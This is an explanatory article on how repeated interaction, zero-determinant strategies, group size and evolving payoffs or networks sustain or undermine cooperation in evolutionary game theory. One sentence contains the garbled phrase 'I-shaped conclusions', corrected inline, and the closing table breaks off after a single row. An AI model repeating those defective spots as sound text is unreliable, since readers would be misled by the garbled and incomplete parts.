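# How Institutions, Alliances and Repeated Pairwise Interaction Keep Cooperation Stable in Evolving Groups

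## What does it mean for cooperation in an evolving group to be stable?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when its members tend to copy or inherit the most successful ones. Biologists began it in the 1970s to explain why fighting animals hold back, and economists, anthropologists and computer scientists have since taken it up. Much of the field is about cooperation, defined narrowly as giving something up so that somebody else benefits. Cooperation often survives, even though anyone who takes the benefit without giving anything up does better. A good part of the theory concerns how long it can last and what could end it. The answer depends on what "stable" means, and theorists use the word in at least three ways.

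### The public goods game

The standard model of cooperation in a group is the public goods game. Each of n players decides whether to contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all n players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. If j of the other players contribute, a contributor earns rc(j+1)/n − c, and a player who withholds, called a defector or free rider, earns rcj/n. The dilemma arises when r lies between 1 and n, because each contribution then increases the group's total payoff but returns less to the contributor than he put in.

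In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) simulated a version with eight players, r = 2 and c = 1. Each unit contributed is doubled and split equally, so each player receives a quarter of a unit.

| Contributors among the other seven | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
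| 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

If all eight players contribute, each earns 1. If only one withholds, that player earns 1.75. In every row, withholding earns 0.75 more than contributing, because it saves the contribution of 1 and gives up only the 0.25 that would have come back. So each player does better by withholding, whatever the others do, but if all eight withhold, they all earn 0.

Within any one group, a defector earns exactly 1 more than each contributor, since both receive the same share and only the contributor gives up 1. This differs from the 0.75 a contributor would gain by switching to defection. Both comparisons favour defection here, but in other games they can disagree.

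### Repeated play

When the same players meet round after round, each can base their contribution on what the others did before. A strategy is a rule for doing this, and many models use rules that depend only on the previous round. The strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the past. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Hilbe and colleagues use a group version, proportional tit-for-tat, in which the probability that a player contributes equals the share of the others who contributed in the previous round. If five of the other seven contributed, the player contributes with probability 5/7.

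The effect of repetition is easiest to see in the two-player version of the dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues use a version that pays each player 3 a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The totals below assume that a match lasts ten rounds on average.

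| A player of… | against tit-for-tat | against always cooperate | against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a defector earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 14, while cooperating would have earned 30. The threat of retaliation works only if nobody knows which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when the last round is known, rational players defect in it because no retaliation can follow. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

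### How a population evolves

None of this yet involves evolution. For that, modellers place many players in a population and let strategies spread by imitation. Hilbe and colleagues use 100 players, who meet in randomly formed groups, and work out what each strategy earns on average given how common the other strategies are. At each step one randomly chosen player compares his payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

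1 / (1 + exp[−β × (the other's payoff − own payoff)]).

With a small probability (0.001 in the main runs), a player instead switches to another strategy at random. This represents mutation in biology and experimentation in human learning.

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical physics, where β would be an inverse temperature. In the model, β sets how closely imitation follows payoffs. If the other player earns 0.2 more, the chance of copying him is 55 percent with β = 1 and 88 percent with β = 10. At any finite β, a player can still mistakenly copy the other when the other earns less. With β = 10 and a difference of 0.2, the chance of this is 12 percent. If the two earn the same, the chance of copying is one half for any β.

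In that last case, the new strategy earns exactly what the common one earns, so selection favours neither and its numbers change at random. This is called neutral drift. The new strategy usually disappears, but Nowak and colleagues note that a single neutral newcomer in a population of N players takes over with probability 1/N, or one in a hundred for a population of 100. They use 1/N as a benchmark, so selection favours a new strategy's takeover if a single copy succeeds more often than that.

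### Three meanings of stability

In the classical sense, cooperation is stable when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. In the one-shot eight-player game, only universal defection is an equilibrium. Repetition adds many more. Suppose the other seven players contribute until somebody defects and never contribute again after that. A player who defects then earns 1.75 once and 0 afterward, while one who keeps contributing earns 1 every round. If the chance of a further round is δ, steady contribution earns 1/(1−δ) in expectation, which is more than 1.75 when δ exceeds 3/7. With r = 2, a one-half chance that the game continues is enough for a group of any size.

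In *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022) use results of this sort, which game theorists call folk theorems, to argue that cooperation can be an equilibrium in groups of any size, provided that players care enough about the future, know enough about one another's past actions and cannot tell when the game will end. They add that universal defection is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between, and that the theorems don't determine which one a group will reach. Their claim is therefore compatible with the finding of Hilbe and colleagues that repeated play tends to become less effective at sustaining cooperation as groups grow, because that finding concerns what imitation and chance will produce, not what could persist among players who already expect cooperation from each other.

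In a stricter sense, cooperation is stable if it resists invasion, the spread of a different strategy from a single copy in the population. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" in 1973. Once everybody uses such a strategy, any small minority playing differently earns less and dwindles. According to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, this holds only while the minority stays below a critical share of the population, called the invasion barrier.

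García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes this test. Some strategies are only neutrally stable, meaning that no rare newcomer does better than the residents but some do equally well. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, someone who always cooperates earns 30 in every match, like everyone else, so the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance. A defector who appears while nearly everybody still plays tit-for-tat averages about 14, so defection does not spread. But a defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator, and once these make up more than four ninths of the population, his average passes 30. The unconditional cooperators have then made it possible for defection to spread, which García and van Veelen call an indirect invasion. They report that every equilibrium of the game is open to some invasion of this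 kind.

Finite populations complicate the test further, because even an inferior strategy can spread by chance. Nowak and colleagues therefore count a strategy as stable only if a single newcomer earns less than the residents and has less than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, where N is the population size. A strategy can meet the first condition but not the second.

If every equilibrium has an exit, cooperation can always break down, so the third meaning of stability is the share of the time that cooperation prevails in the long run, in a population that chance keeps disturbing. This measure can lead to a very different conclusion from the other two. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a population with the three strategies in the table. Always defect was the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one where anyone who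 switched strategy alone would do worse. Yet the population cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate and back to always defect, and under some conditions it spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

Long-run shares are sensitive to modelling choices, though, and I-shaped conclusions from a short list of strategies deserve some suspicion.

[Correction to the sentence above: "I-shaped conclusions" should read "firm conclusions".]

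García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that this trio contains two cooperative strategies and only one that defects, so random switching alone would put two thirds of the players on a cooperative strategy if payoffs had no influence. When they allowed every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell by what they call a modest but noticeable amount. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, reach a related conclusion from simulations of a two-player game with an extra, half-cooperative action. How common a type of equilibrium became depended on both how easily random switching produced it and how well it resisted invasion.

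The copying rule also affects the result. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) study players who have no memory and either contribute or withhold. They prove that if every defector earns more than every contributor whenever both are present, imitation keeps the long-run share of contributors at or below one half. Unbiased random switching would give one half if payoffs were equal, and the defectors' advantage can only lower that share. The ceiling of one half holds even where contributing is in each player's own interest. When r is 12 in the eight-player game, a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 he contributes, but defectors beside him still earn 1 more than he does, so imitators copy them. Foster and colleagues find that the share can exceed one half if players compare their payoff with what they themselves would earn by switching. It can also exceed one half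 when players use reciprocal strategies, because a defector among tit-for-tat players no longer earns more than they do.

Equilibrium is therefore too weak a standard for an evolving group. Cooperation is stable in a useful sense if rare defectors cannot spread by doing better than cooperators or, in models where random change never stops, if the group cooperates most of the time in the long run.

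### Starting cooperation and keeping it going

A population of defectors can also resist invasion. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 a match, while the defectors earn 10 against each other. In a very large population, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than one player in 17 uses it, and selection removes it below that share. Nowak and colleagues show that in a smaller population, tit-for-tat can pass this threshold by chance. With ten-round matches and weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players whenever N is at least four. Under stronger selection, this holds only if the population is also below a certain size, because selection removes the first few tit-for-tat players too reliably in larger ones.

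The strategies that start cooperation need not be the ones that maintain it. Hilbe and colleagues began some simulations with groups of four in a population made up entirely of defectors. A forgiving strategy, whose users always contribute after full cooperation and sometimes overlook a defection, could not establish itself alone, but it spread once proportional tit-for-tat was also available. In an endlessly repeated game, a lone proportional tit-for-tat player among defectors soon stops contributing and earns the same as they do, so the strategy can enter by drift and make it possible for the forgiving strategy to spread. García and Traulsen think starting cooperation is usually harder than maintaining it, and they point out that the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy doesn't describe how a population comes to adopt one.

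### Three further mechanisms

Human societies nonetheless cooperate in groups far larger than those in which repeated play sustains cooperation in the simulations. Hilbe and colleagues suggest three mechanisms that could explain this. Members can interact in pairs alongside the group project, which lets them reward or punish particular people for their contributions. Some members can form an alliance and coordinate their moves, which gives them more influence over the rest than they have separately. Or the group can set up a central institution that penalises free riders.

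Hilbe and colleagues add that each of these mechanisms is costly and so needs its own evolutionary explanation. They expect such mechanisms to evolve only where cheaper ways of establishing cooperation fail. An institution that fines defectors may well make contributing worthwhile, but somebody has to pay for the institution, and a player who contributes to the pool but not to the institution is also free riding.

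## Why does repeated play stop protecting cooperation as groups grow?

When two players interact, one who responds to a defection by refusing to cooperate hurts only the defector, but in a public goods game, a player who withholds his contribution takes the same amount from every other member of the group, including those who contributed. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, a review of how group size affects helping behaviour, point out that he can also react only to what the others did as a whole, not to each member separately. They estimate that one member's influence on the rest therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the group size.

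Take proportional tit-for-tat, whose users contribute with probability j/(n−1) after j of the others contributed. If one member of a fully cooperative group of eight defects, each of the other seven lowers his probability of contributing from 1 to 6/7. Together they withhold one contribution, on average, in the next round. The total is one contribution in a group of any size, but the defector's share of it is r/n, which falls as the group grows. His gain from defecting rises at the same time. With r = 2 and c = 1, the amounts are:

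| Group size | Gain from defecting once | Loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Retaliation continues in later rounds, so the defector may still lose in the end, but in a large group he stays ahead for longer. The equilibrium described earlier, in which everybody stops contributing for good after one defection, avoids this dilution, but it also means that a single mistake ends cooperation.

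### Strategies that tie payoffs together

How much retaliation does a group need? A family of strategies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 makes it possible to calculate this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these strategies let one player fix a linear relation between his own payoff and the other's. They are known as zero-determinant (ZD) strategies because they make certain determinants in the mathematics vanish. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the theory to groups of any size. A player with a ZD strategy ensures that

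others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

whatever the others do. The payoffs are averages per round in a game that never ends. The baseline l is what each player earns if the whole group uses the same ZD strategy. The slope s measures how closely the others' payoff follows his own. With a slope of 0.8, a loss of 1 to him goes with an average loss of 0.8 to each of them, so the higher the slope, the more the others share in any loss they cause him.

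It may seem odd that one player can impose such a relation on seven others. He needs to remember only the last round. He counts his own last move as 1 if he contributed and 0 if he did not, and then adjusts it:

next probability of contributing = last move + φ × [s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l − others' average payoff]

Here the payoffs are those of the last round, and φ is a positive constant that sets how strongly he reacts. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, explain why this works. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so its round-to-round changes must average out to zero over a long game. The expression in brackets must then average zero too, which gives the relation above.

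Several familiar strategies belong to this family. In the eight-player game, they have these values:

| Strategy | Baseline l | Slope s | Others' average if he earns x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 3/7 | 0.43x |
| Extortionate (example) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8x |
| Proportional tit-for-tat | drops out | 1 | x |
| Generous (example) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8x + 0.2 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 3/7 | 0.43x + 0.57 |

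An extortionate strategy has the payoff for universal defection as its baseline and a slope between 0 and 1, so its user never earns less than the others' average. A generous strategy has the payoff for full cooperation as its baseline, and its user never earns more than the others' average. Proportional tit-for-tat is fair, meaning its user earns exactly the others' average. The generous player in the table always contributes after full cooperation. If he contributed and one of the seven others did not, he contributes again with probability 0.91, compared with 0.86 for proportional tit-for-tat. If he was the only contributor, he contributes again with probability 0.35.

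Zero-determinant (ZD) strategies give a player less control in a group than in a pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extortionist can claim an arbitrarily large multiple of what the other player earns. Under Hilbe and colleagues' formula, a lone extortionist in the eight-player game can get at most 7/3 of the others' average, which he gets by always defecting. A ZD player can also set the others' average payoff at a chosen level, but with r = 2 he can do this alone only in groups of up to four. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* separately proves that such strategies exist in groups, and also concludes that a ZD player's influence weakens as the group grows. Allies who coordinate can regain some of this control.

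### How generous can a group afford to be?

Suppose all n players use the same generous strategy. Each earns L = rc − c. If a defector replaces one of them, each remaining generous player earns L − d, where d is the loss the defector causes each of them. What does the defector earn?

Consider one of the generous players. The others are n − 2 generous players, who earn L − d each, and the defector, who earns D. Their average is

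[(n − 2)(L − d) + D] / (n − 1).

The ZD relation requires this average to equal s(L − d) + (1 − s)L, which simplifies to L − sd. Solving for D gives

D = (n − 1)(L − sd) − (n − 2)(L − d) = L + d[(n − 2) − (n − 1)s].

The defector would have earned L by being generous like everyone else. Since d is positive, defection pays whenever (n − 1)s is less than n − 2, or

s < 1 − 1/(n − 1).

With a slope of 0.8, the two sides are equal at six players. In larger groups, a lone defector does better than the generous players did before he arrived. The following results are for r = 2 and c = 1, where everyone earns 1 under full cooperation:

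| Group size | How often the generous players contribute | Each generous player earns | The defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% of rounds | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 68% | 0.51 | 1.20 |

In the group of eight, the generous players retaliate by withholding contributions in about a third of all rounds, but they still contribute often enough that the defector gains by defecting. To deter him, they would need a slope above 0.857. That threshold rises to 0.947 in a group of 20 and 0.99 in a group of 100, which leaves hardly any room for generosity.

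A group could avoid the problem by using proportional tit-for-tat, whose slope of 1 is above the limit at any group size. But this strategy recovers poorly from mistakes. If one of eight such players defects by accident and nobody errs again, the group has a one in eight chance of ending up in universal defection. Generous players can recover because they forgive some defections, and the limit determines how much they can forgive without inviting exploitation.

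Chen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when strategies evolve gradually. They studied groups in which everyone uses a ZD strategy and small changes in strategy spread if they earn more. The baseline rises until everyone cooperates if the slope is above the threshold, and falls until everyone defects if it is below. These results assume an endless game in which later rounds count as much as earlier ones. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) shows that the relations players can enforce depend strongly on how much they discount later rounds.

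### What happens when strategies compete

The limit describes a single defector, but an evolving population contains many strategies at once. Hilbe and colleagues (2015) simulated 100 players choosing among the five strategies in the first table of ZD results, with r = 2 and slopes of 0.8 for the extortionate and generous strategies. The population cycled between cooperation and defection in groups of four, but only defectors and extortionists spread in groups of eight. Averaged over ten million steps, the generous strategy was the most common in groups of up to five players, while selfish strategies did better in larger groups. These results roughly match the limit of six.

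In groups of eight, generous players failed to take over because defectors did better against them. Generous players could still get started in groups this large. A lone generous player among seven defectors loses 0.18 a round, but proportional tit-for-tat and extortion both earn 0 among defectors, so either can enter by neutral drift and make it possible for generous players to follow, as proportional tit-for-tat does in groups of four.

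Five strategies are a narrow choice, so Hilbe and colleagues repeated the exercise with all memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. They set r at 2.4 and introduced ten million random newcomers, one at a time, into a population that began with defectors. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and fell as the groups grew to seven.

The most successful cooperative strategy in these runs was win-stay lose-shift, not a generous strategy. Its users contribute only if all members made the same choice in the previous round, whether to contribute or withhold. One defection makes everyone else withhold in the next round, so the punishment does not weaken as the group grows. If the defector also withholds in that round, players using the strategy all contribute again in the following one. In the eight-player game, someone who always defects against such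 players earns 1.75 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.875, while cooperating would earn 1 per round. In general, win-stay lose-shift is a Nash equilibrium if r is at least 2n/(n+1), which is always below 2.

The population nevertheless spent less time near win-stay lose-shift as groups grew, from more than 20 percent of its time in groups of fewer than five to 12 percent in groups of seven. "Near" means within the 1 percent of strategies most similar to it, so even 12 percent is twelve times what chance would produce. The always-defect and extortion strategies became more common as group size increased.

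Hilbe and colleagues also asked whether one player who never changed strategy could get the others in the group to cooperate. The others tried out the five strategies and tended to keep those with higher payoffs. In small groups, they tended to become cooperative if his strategy was extortionate, fair or generous, and often became selfish if he always defected or always cooperated. Proportional tit-for-tat gave him the highest payoff. In groups of eight, his strategy had little effect on the others, except that unconditional cooperation led them to defect. His payoff fell as group size increased, whichever strategy he used.

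### An older argument for the same conclusion

Boyd and Richerson argued in 1988 that reciprocity has trouble in large groups, but for a different reason. They considered players who help if at least a certain number of the others helped in the previous round. Powers and Lehmann explain that when groups form at random, the only stable rule of this kind is to help if all the others did. A more lenient rule lets a defector benefit from the others' help.

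A rule this strict can hardly spread when it is rare. Its users stop helping if their group contains even one defector, so the rule gains an advantage only if at least one group consists entirely of users. If a tenth of the population uses the rule, the chance that a randomly formed pair consists entirely of users is one in a hundred. For a group of eight, the chance is one in a hundred million. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the 1988 result as a prediction that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are very closely related.

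The prediction depends on the all-or-nothing rule. In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa let players vary how much they give in proportion to the average contribution of the others, and reported that this change alone significantly alters the result. Proportional tit-for-tat similarly adjusts its probability of contributing, and it can enter a population of defectors without a whole group of its own. That removes much of Boyd and Richerson's obstacle, but the limit on generosity remains, because generous ZD strategies also adjust in proportion and still fail in large groups.

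### Could larger groups simply be more productive?

With r fixed at 2, a contributor recovers half of his contribution in a group of four and a fiftieth in a group of 100. Cooperation may therefore do worse in large groups in these models because contributing is less worthwhile there. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) studied win-stay lose-shift under the name "all-or-none". According to Hilbe and colleagues, that paper showed that the strategy remains successful in larger groups if r grows in proportion to n, so that each contributor always recovers the same share.

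This is a serious qualification, but generous strategies still struggle in larger groups because the limit on the slope depends on n, not r. Chen and colleagues kept r/n at 0.75, so contributors recovered three quarters of what they gave at every group size. Against defectors, generous players needed a population of at least 3 to dominate when playing in pairs, 5 in groups of three and 12 in groups of five. In groups of ten, they lost at every population size tested, up to 1,000.

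The slope in that contest was 0.91, slightly above the limit of 0.89 for ten players. A lone defector earned less than the generous players (6.3 a round against 6.5 if nobody makes mistakes). But once a little over a third of the population defects, defectors earn more under the same payoffs, and by enough to win the contest in the long run. So generosity needs a slope above the limit to last, but that may not be enough.

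It is also doubtful that r often grows with n. To keep r/n at 0.75, a group of 100 would have to multiply every contribution by 75. Powers and Lehmann describe cases where returns increase at first. Bark beetles must attack a conifer in large numbers to overcome its resin, so an extra beetle achieves little until the group nears the number required. African wild dogs may likewise need a pack of a certain size for hunting together to be worth the energy. But returns diminish as other resources run short. A second sentinel is unlikely to double a group's chance of spotting a predator. Where a common resource such as a fishery or a pasture is already limited, we cannot expect more contributors to raise the return on each contribution in proportion. The reply works best for tasks that require many participants, in groups no larger than the task requires.

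### Longer memory and larger populations

Players might also do better if they remembered more than one round, because they could then detect and punish a player who defects only now and then. Longer memory increases the proportion of cooperative strategies that can resist every rare rival, which makes a population more likely to evolve one. It does not make the best cooperative strategy harder to invade, because some memory-one strategies already resist all such rivals.

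Longer memory helps mainly in small groups. In a simulated population of ten with r = 1.2 and c = 1, where memory length could evolve, players who met in pairs developed longer memories and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played in one group, memory reached only two rounds and defection remained dominant. One player's punishment is too diluted in a large group for better timing to help much. People also misremember who cooperated. Powers and Lehmann cite an experiment in which people trying to recall whether each of 15 group members had cooperated the last time were wrong 24 percent of the time.

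Another doubt about the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues is that their population of 100 may have been too small. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that populations of this size can understate cooperation even in pairs. In his simulations, each player could pay a cost to give the other a benefit, and populations of 100 often failed to cooperate. Populations of 1,000 or more could cooperate most of the time even when the cost was as high as 99.7 percent of the benefit, provided that players tried new strategies fairly often and imitation depended strongly enough on payoffs. Nowak attributes the improvement to a greater variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

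He did not test larger groups. Chen and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 with groups of ten, but new strategies were rare in their model, so it lacked the variety that Nowak found important. In theory, a large enough population has some cooperative strategies that no rare rival can profitably invade, whatever the group size. But these strategies become scarcer relative to their defecting counterparts as groups grow. A large and varied population might therefore sustain cooperation in groups of eight or ten where existing simulations show it failing, but these results do not settle the question.

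Cooperation also falls with group size among people, and not only because the incentives get worse. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had participants play repeated dilemmas in groups of different sizes. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone deviation from either the same, so that cooperation required equally patient players in every group. Cooperation still fell as the number of players rose, although less so in the versions of the game where it was low to begin with. They attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do. If a player thinks each of the others is independently 90 percent likely to cooperate, he can be fairly confident in a pair, but in a group of eight he should put the chance that all seven others cooperate at about 48 percent.

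## What else can bring down cooperation that is already established?

Cooperation can also collapse in small groups, and even between two players, where retaliation has its full effect. In each model below, a population reaches cooperation and then loses it because cooperation changes a condition that sustained it.

### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players, and once they exceed four ninths of the population, defectors can spread too. In a population of 100, that takes 45 unconditional cooperators. Since neither cooperative strategy has an advantage over the other, a single unconditional cooperator has a one in 45 chance of starting a line of imitators that grows to 45 before dying out. The population runs this risk each time a player tries unconditional cooperation.

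Defectors then spread and replace the unconditional cooperators. Once those cooperators are gone, tit-for-tat recovers in a large population if enough players still use it. Otherwise, everyone ends up defecting.

Defection can end in a similar way. García and van Veelen describe a path through "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player. Among defectors, its users always defect and earn 10 a match like everyone else, so the strategy can spread by chance. A newcomer who cooperates in the first two rounds and copies after that earns only about 8 against a defector. Against a suspicious player he gets nothing in the first round, but both cooperate from then on and he earns 27. He does better than the defectors once a little over a tenth of the population is suspicious. Cooperation then returns, and the drift towards unconditional cooperation can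 start again.

In simulations with more than 500 players, indirect invasions of this kind accounted for over 80 percent of the moves from one equilibrium to another, and with 1,000 players they accounted for up to 100 percent. García and van Veelen set no limit on the complexity of strategies, and they conclude that cleverer strategies would not stop the cycle. Chance played a smaller part in the cycle that Imhof and colleagues found. García and Traulsen point out that the model slightly lowered the payoff of tit-for-tat players for using a more complex strategy, so unconditional cooperators earned slightly more than tit-for-tat players.

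The underlying problem is that reciprocators and unconditional cooperators behave identically as long as nobody defects. Mistakes reveal the difference, but they don't always favour the reciprocator. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating and earns more. Win-stay lose-shift does better, because a player using it who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and goes on defecting, so the unconditional cooperator loses out by being lenient. But with these payoffs, a player who always defects earns about 31 a match against win-stay lose-shift, slightly more than the 30 for cooperating.

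How long cooperation lasts between collapses depends on how often players try random strategies. Nowak counted a population as cooperative from the moment its average payoff rose above 90 percent of the maximum until it fell below 70 percent. In populations of 100, these cooperative spells became shorter as players experimented more often. In populations of 500 and 1,000, the spells stayed the same length or became longer, until experimentation was so frequent that it overwhelmed selection. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time when each player had a 0.5 to 5 percent chance of trying a random strategy at each step. When that chance was below 0.01 percent, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating.

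The cycles García and van Veelen found do not contradict Nowak's result, because they used a rate of 0.01 percent, although their strategies also changed in a different way. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) had already found, in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, that experimentation helps cooperation in populations of no more than 200. Experimentation shortens spells of cooperation in small populations, so it presumably helps there by shortening spells of defection even more.

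### Higher stakes

The models so far keep the payoffs fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let them evolve along with the strategies. Two players meet repeatedly, and each can pay a cost C to cooperate. A player whose partner cooperates receives a benefit B. The population of 100 starts with B = 3 and C = 1, and at first only strategies change. Most populations become cooperative. After that, half of all mutations change a player's strategy and half change his payoffs, raising or lowering his B by up to 0.1. His C changes too, because the model assumes that larger benefits come with larger costs:

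B = 1.25C + 1.75

Among cooperators, everyone earns B − C, which equals 0.25C + 1.75. A player with a higher C therefore earns more, and others copy him. But the higher stakes make reciprocity harder to sustain. Against a player who always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q, someone who always defects earns qB a round, while someone who cooperates earns B − C. The forgiving player therefore deters defection only if q is below (B − C)/B. Stewart and Plotkin call the inverse of this fraction, B/(B − C), the temptation to defect.

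| Cost C | Benefit B | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Temptation B/(B − C) | Highest safe rate of forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 33% |

Many strategies that were safe at the original stakes are therefore no longer safe. Stewart and Plotkin derive exact conditions for a memory-one strategy to resist every rare rival. When C rises from 1 to 7, the share of resistant strategies falls from 71 to 21 percent among those that always continue mutual cooperation, and rises from 13 to 30 percent among those that always continue mutual defection. The population becomes mostly defectors, and its average payoff often falls even though mutual cooperation would now yield more than ever. Once everybody defects, nobody incurs C or receives B, so selection does not push the stakes back down.

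The collapse also occurred when selection was weak, when strategies changed only in small steps, and when payoffs changed a thousand times less often than strategies. But whether cooperation collapsed depended on how benefits and costs were related and on who controlled them. Cooperation survived if the benefit B could grow while the cost C stayed fixed. If costs rose faster than benefits, mutual cooperation gave higher payoffs at lower stakes, so selection reduced the stakes and a population of defectors became cooperative.

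Cooperation also increased if each player's mutations changed the benefit his partner received instead of his own. Raising the stakes then means giving up more for somebody else's gain, so selection works against it. This exception matters because in many kinds of help the giver decides how much the other receives. The original assumption, that mutations change a player's own benefit, fits cases where a player can get more out of the same help. Stewart and Plotkin's example is the Vibrionaceae, a family of marine bacteria which release molecules that collect iron for any cell nearby. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake of these molecules brings it more iron but also uses more energy.

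In Scientific American's *Game Theory Calls Cooperation into Question*, Hilbe expected others to examine how the result depends on its assumptions and thought cooperation might be rescued. The variants already show that it can be, so the collapse is a risk of one kind of trade-off rather than a general law.

### Links to strangers

Cooperation can also change who meets whom. Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, modelled a network of 100 individuals. At each step, one dies at random and another reproduces, and those who earn more are more likely to reproduce. The newcomer nearly always cooperates or defects as its parent does. It links to its parent, to each of the parent's contacts with probability p<sub>n</sub>, and to each other individual with probability p<sub>r</sub>. A cooperator pays a fixed cost C and provides a total benefit B, which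 its contacts share equally. Nobody retaliates, and cooperation lasts only if cooperators' contacts are mostly other cooperators.

With fixed linking probabilities, this happens when p<sub>r</sub> is low, because newcomers then stay among their parent's contacts, who tend to behave as the parent does. Akçay next let offspring inherit the linking probabilities too, with small random changes. The simulations started with B = 2, C = 0.5 and a p<sub>r</sub> of 0.001, and cooperation soon became established. But in a population of cooperators, almost any new contact is beneficial. A cooperator who already has nine contacts gives a tenth 0.2, and the newcomer loses nothing by linking. Individuals who link at random more often therefore leave more offspring, and p<sub>r</sub> rises. Defectors then become as likely as cooperators to link with cooperators, and they take over.

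A charge for each link can prevent this by removing the incentive to collect contacts, but the charge has to be larger when the benefit of cooperation is larger. At moderate to high charges, raising B first made cooperation more common and then less common, because it also made random links more attractive. The charge can also outweigh the gains from cooperation. With B = 2, a charge of 0.4 per link produced more cooperation than no charge, but lower average fitness.

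Under two other conditions, lower charges were enough to rescue cooperation. One was an extra benefit that arises only when two cooperators meet, which Akçay compares to the gain that reciprocators get from each other. The networks then became very sparse, however. The other was a high p<sub>n</sub> maintained by some outside cause, as when young animals stay close to their mothers. Offspring then inherit most of their parent's links, including the random ones, and bear the charges for them, so each random link leads to more charges across the whole line of descent.

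Charging for links does not always work. In a version where cooperators incurred a separate cost for each contact and gave each the same benefit, the charges did not help. Whenever cooperation could evolve in that version, the benefit of a link to a cooperator exceeded the charge for it, so random links still multiplied.

Akçay expects that selectiveness about partners would also erode, because it has little value when nearly everyone cooperates. Unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players for the same reason. Earlier models of pairs suggest that choosiness lasts if mutation or immigration maintains enough variety, much as variety slows the drift in Nowak's large populations.

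### Contributions of any size

Most of these models allow only two actions, cooperating or defecting. But people who share food or look after each other's children can choose how much to give, so reciprocity can also fail in another way.

Suppose two players each start a round with ten coins. The first gives the second any number of them, the second replies with any number of his own, and each coin given is worth two to whoever receives it. In repeated play, each player bases his gift on the other's last one. An escalating player gives more than he received whenever he can, and a de-escalating player gives less. An "ambiguous" player answers small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. He might give 3 coins in reply to nothing and 8 in reply to 10.

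Two escalating players end up giving all ten coins every round, for a net gain of 10 each. How strictly they would respond to a smaller gift then makes no difference to what they earn, so it can drift. It matters a great deal when an ambiguous player arrives, as these two cases show:

| Escalating player's reply to 0 coins | His reply to 10 coins | Ambiguous player's eventual gift | Escalating player's eventual gift | Ambiguous player's net gain |
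|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
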